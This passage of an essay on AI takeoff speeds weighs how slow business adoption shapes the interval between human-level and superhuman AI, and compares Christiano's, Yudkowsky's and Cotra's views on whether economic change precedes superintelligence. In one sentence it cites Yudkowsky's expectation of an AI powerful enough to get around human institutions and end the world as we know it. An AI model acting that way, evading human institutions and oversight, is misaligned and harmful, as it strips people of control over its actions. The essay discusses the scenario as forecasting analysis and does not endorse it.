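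There is plenty of evidence that adoption takes time. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways despite their low rate of injury crashes. Companies also have to change how they organize work, and customers have to trust the result. Shulman expects new companies staffed only by AI to drive out those that rely on human decisions. The new companies would avoid the reorganization, but they would still need permits, suppliers and customers.

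Slow adoption does not guarantee a mild transition. If businesses take ten years to adopt human-level AI, and the step from human-level to clearly superhuman AI takes three, most of them will have barely started when superhuman AI arrives. Davidson estimated that AI would take three years to go from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Even that pace would give most large organizations very little time at any one level of AI.

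Slow adoption would also hold back the rest of the economy much more than the research that closes the gap, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it, without asking a regulator or persuading a customer. This would make it more likely that superhuman AI arrives while the economy still looks fairly ordinary.

### Whether large economic changes come first

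In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued for the opposite sequence. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve growth several times faster than today's.

Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse AI would have almost as much effect as a very powerful one. If so, weaker AI would transform the world before the strongest AI existed. The slower the takeoff in this sense, the more the economy would change before superintelligence.

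When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later discussed the essay, Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner. He said the impact would come sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to be further from the present. The correction is fair, because if the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes a long time, economic change could come before superintelligence without coming any earlier in calendar time.

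Yudkowsky also denied that a slightly worse AI would have nearly as much effect. He said nobody can point to an earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI powerful enough to get around human institutions suddenly ended the world as we know it. He expected this partly because adoption is slow. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would make little difference while approval still took months. These delays, which Narayanan and Kapoor see as a source of stability, could therefore hide how capable AI had become.

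Amazon is a poor comparison for AI that people can employ in ordinary jobs, because an AI that does an accountant's work 10% worse than a person, at a hundredth of the price, is already valuable. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for inventions that work only when every part is present, such as a self-replicating factory.

The four-year test is also less informative about the gap than it seems. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can fully replace people and that AI's output triples every year. Under these assumptions, the economy first doubles within a single year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much, which raises total output from two to four times human output. The economy also doubled over the previous four years, as AI went from producing almost nothing to matching human output, so this takeoff barely counts as slow.

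If AI's output grew fivefold a year instead, the economy's first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced a third as much as people. The economy would have grown by only about 50% over the previous four years, even with human output growing 3% a year. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though no AI would have to be better than a human worker. Research effort grows fivefold a year in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, but output would probably grow more slowly because of physical bottlenecks.

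It now looks less likely that an economic boom will come before superintelligence, as Christiano expected in 2018. The world economy is not close to doubling in four years, and in 2026 Christiano gave a one in three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if nobody slows development. If it did, it would come before the boom.

### Which effects depend on the gap

Economic output can therefore fail to reflect rapid progress in AI, or rise rapidly without any superhuman AI. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and other hardware, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would then make each calendar year.

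People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first spend months improving its own software until it was far beyond any human, while physical technology barely changed. It would then produce centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or even days. On the slower view, AI can keep accelerating only if it also automates the production of chips and everything else it runs on. The world would still become unrecognizable within years, but people would see new factories and machines along the way. Many sceptics expect no takeoff. They think AI might speed up research modestly, or only keep it from slowing down.

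Cotra's measure has a practical advantage because people mean very different things by "AGI" and "superintelligence". She suspects that those who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a weaker kind of AI. They would then predict a longer gap between AGI and superintelligence, even if they agreed with everyone else about what will happen. However, her measure is slower to register a change, because physical technology would give little warning if AI first improved only its own software.

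By this measure, much of the economic disruption could happen without crossing the gap. An accountant loses work when AI can do accounts well enough at a lower price, and it makes little difference whether superhuman AI also exists. A long crossing would give people time between AI matching ordinary accountants and AI matching the best, but falling prices and rapid copying could still make each stage abrupt. The effect could also be large without being explosive. Jones calculates that if AI raised annual growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, people would be about 50 times richer after 150 years. At 1.8%, they would be about 15 times richer.

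The strain on governments depends more on the pace of technology than on how clever any single AI is. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If enough expert-level AIs can produce a century of progress in a decade, governments would face this strain even with a long gap. A long gap would at least let them learn from accidents with expert-level AI, and get advice from it, before they faced anything stronger.

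The balance of power between countries and companies depends much more directly on the gap. Suppose one country is six months ahead of its rivals in AI. If expert-level AI makes technology advance ten times as fast as before, that lead equals about five years of ordinary progress, which is serious, but a determined rival might survive it. If the leader reaches superintelligence within those six months and Cotra's fast view is right, the lead could equal centuries of progress in weapons.
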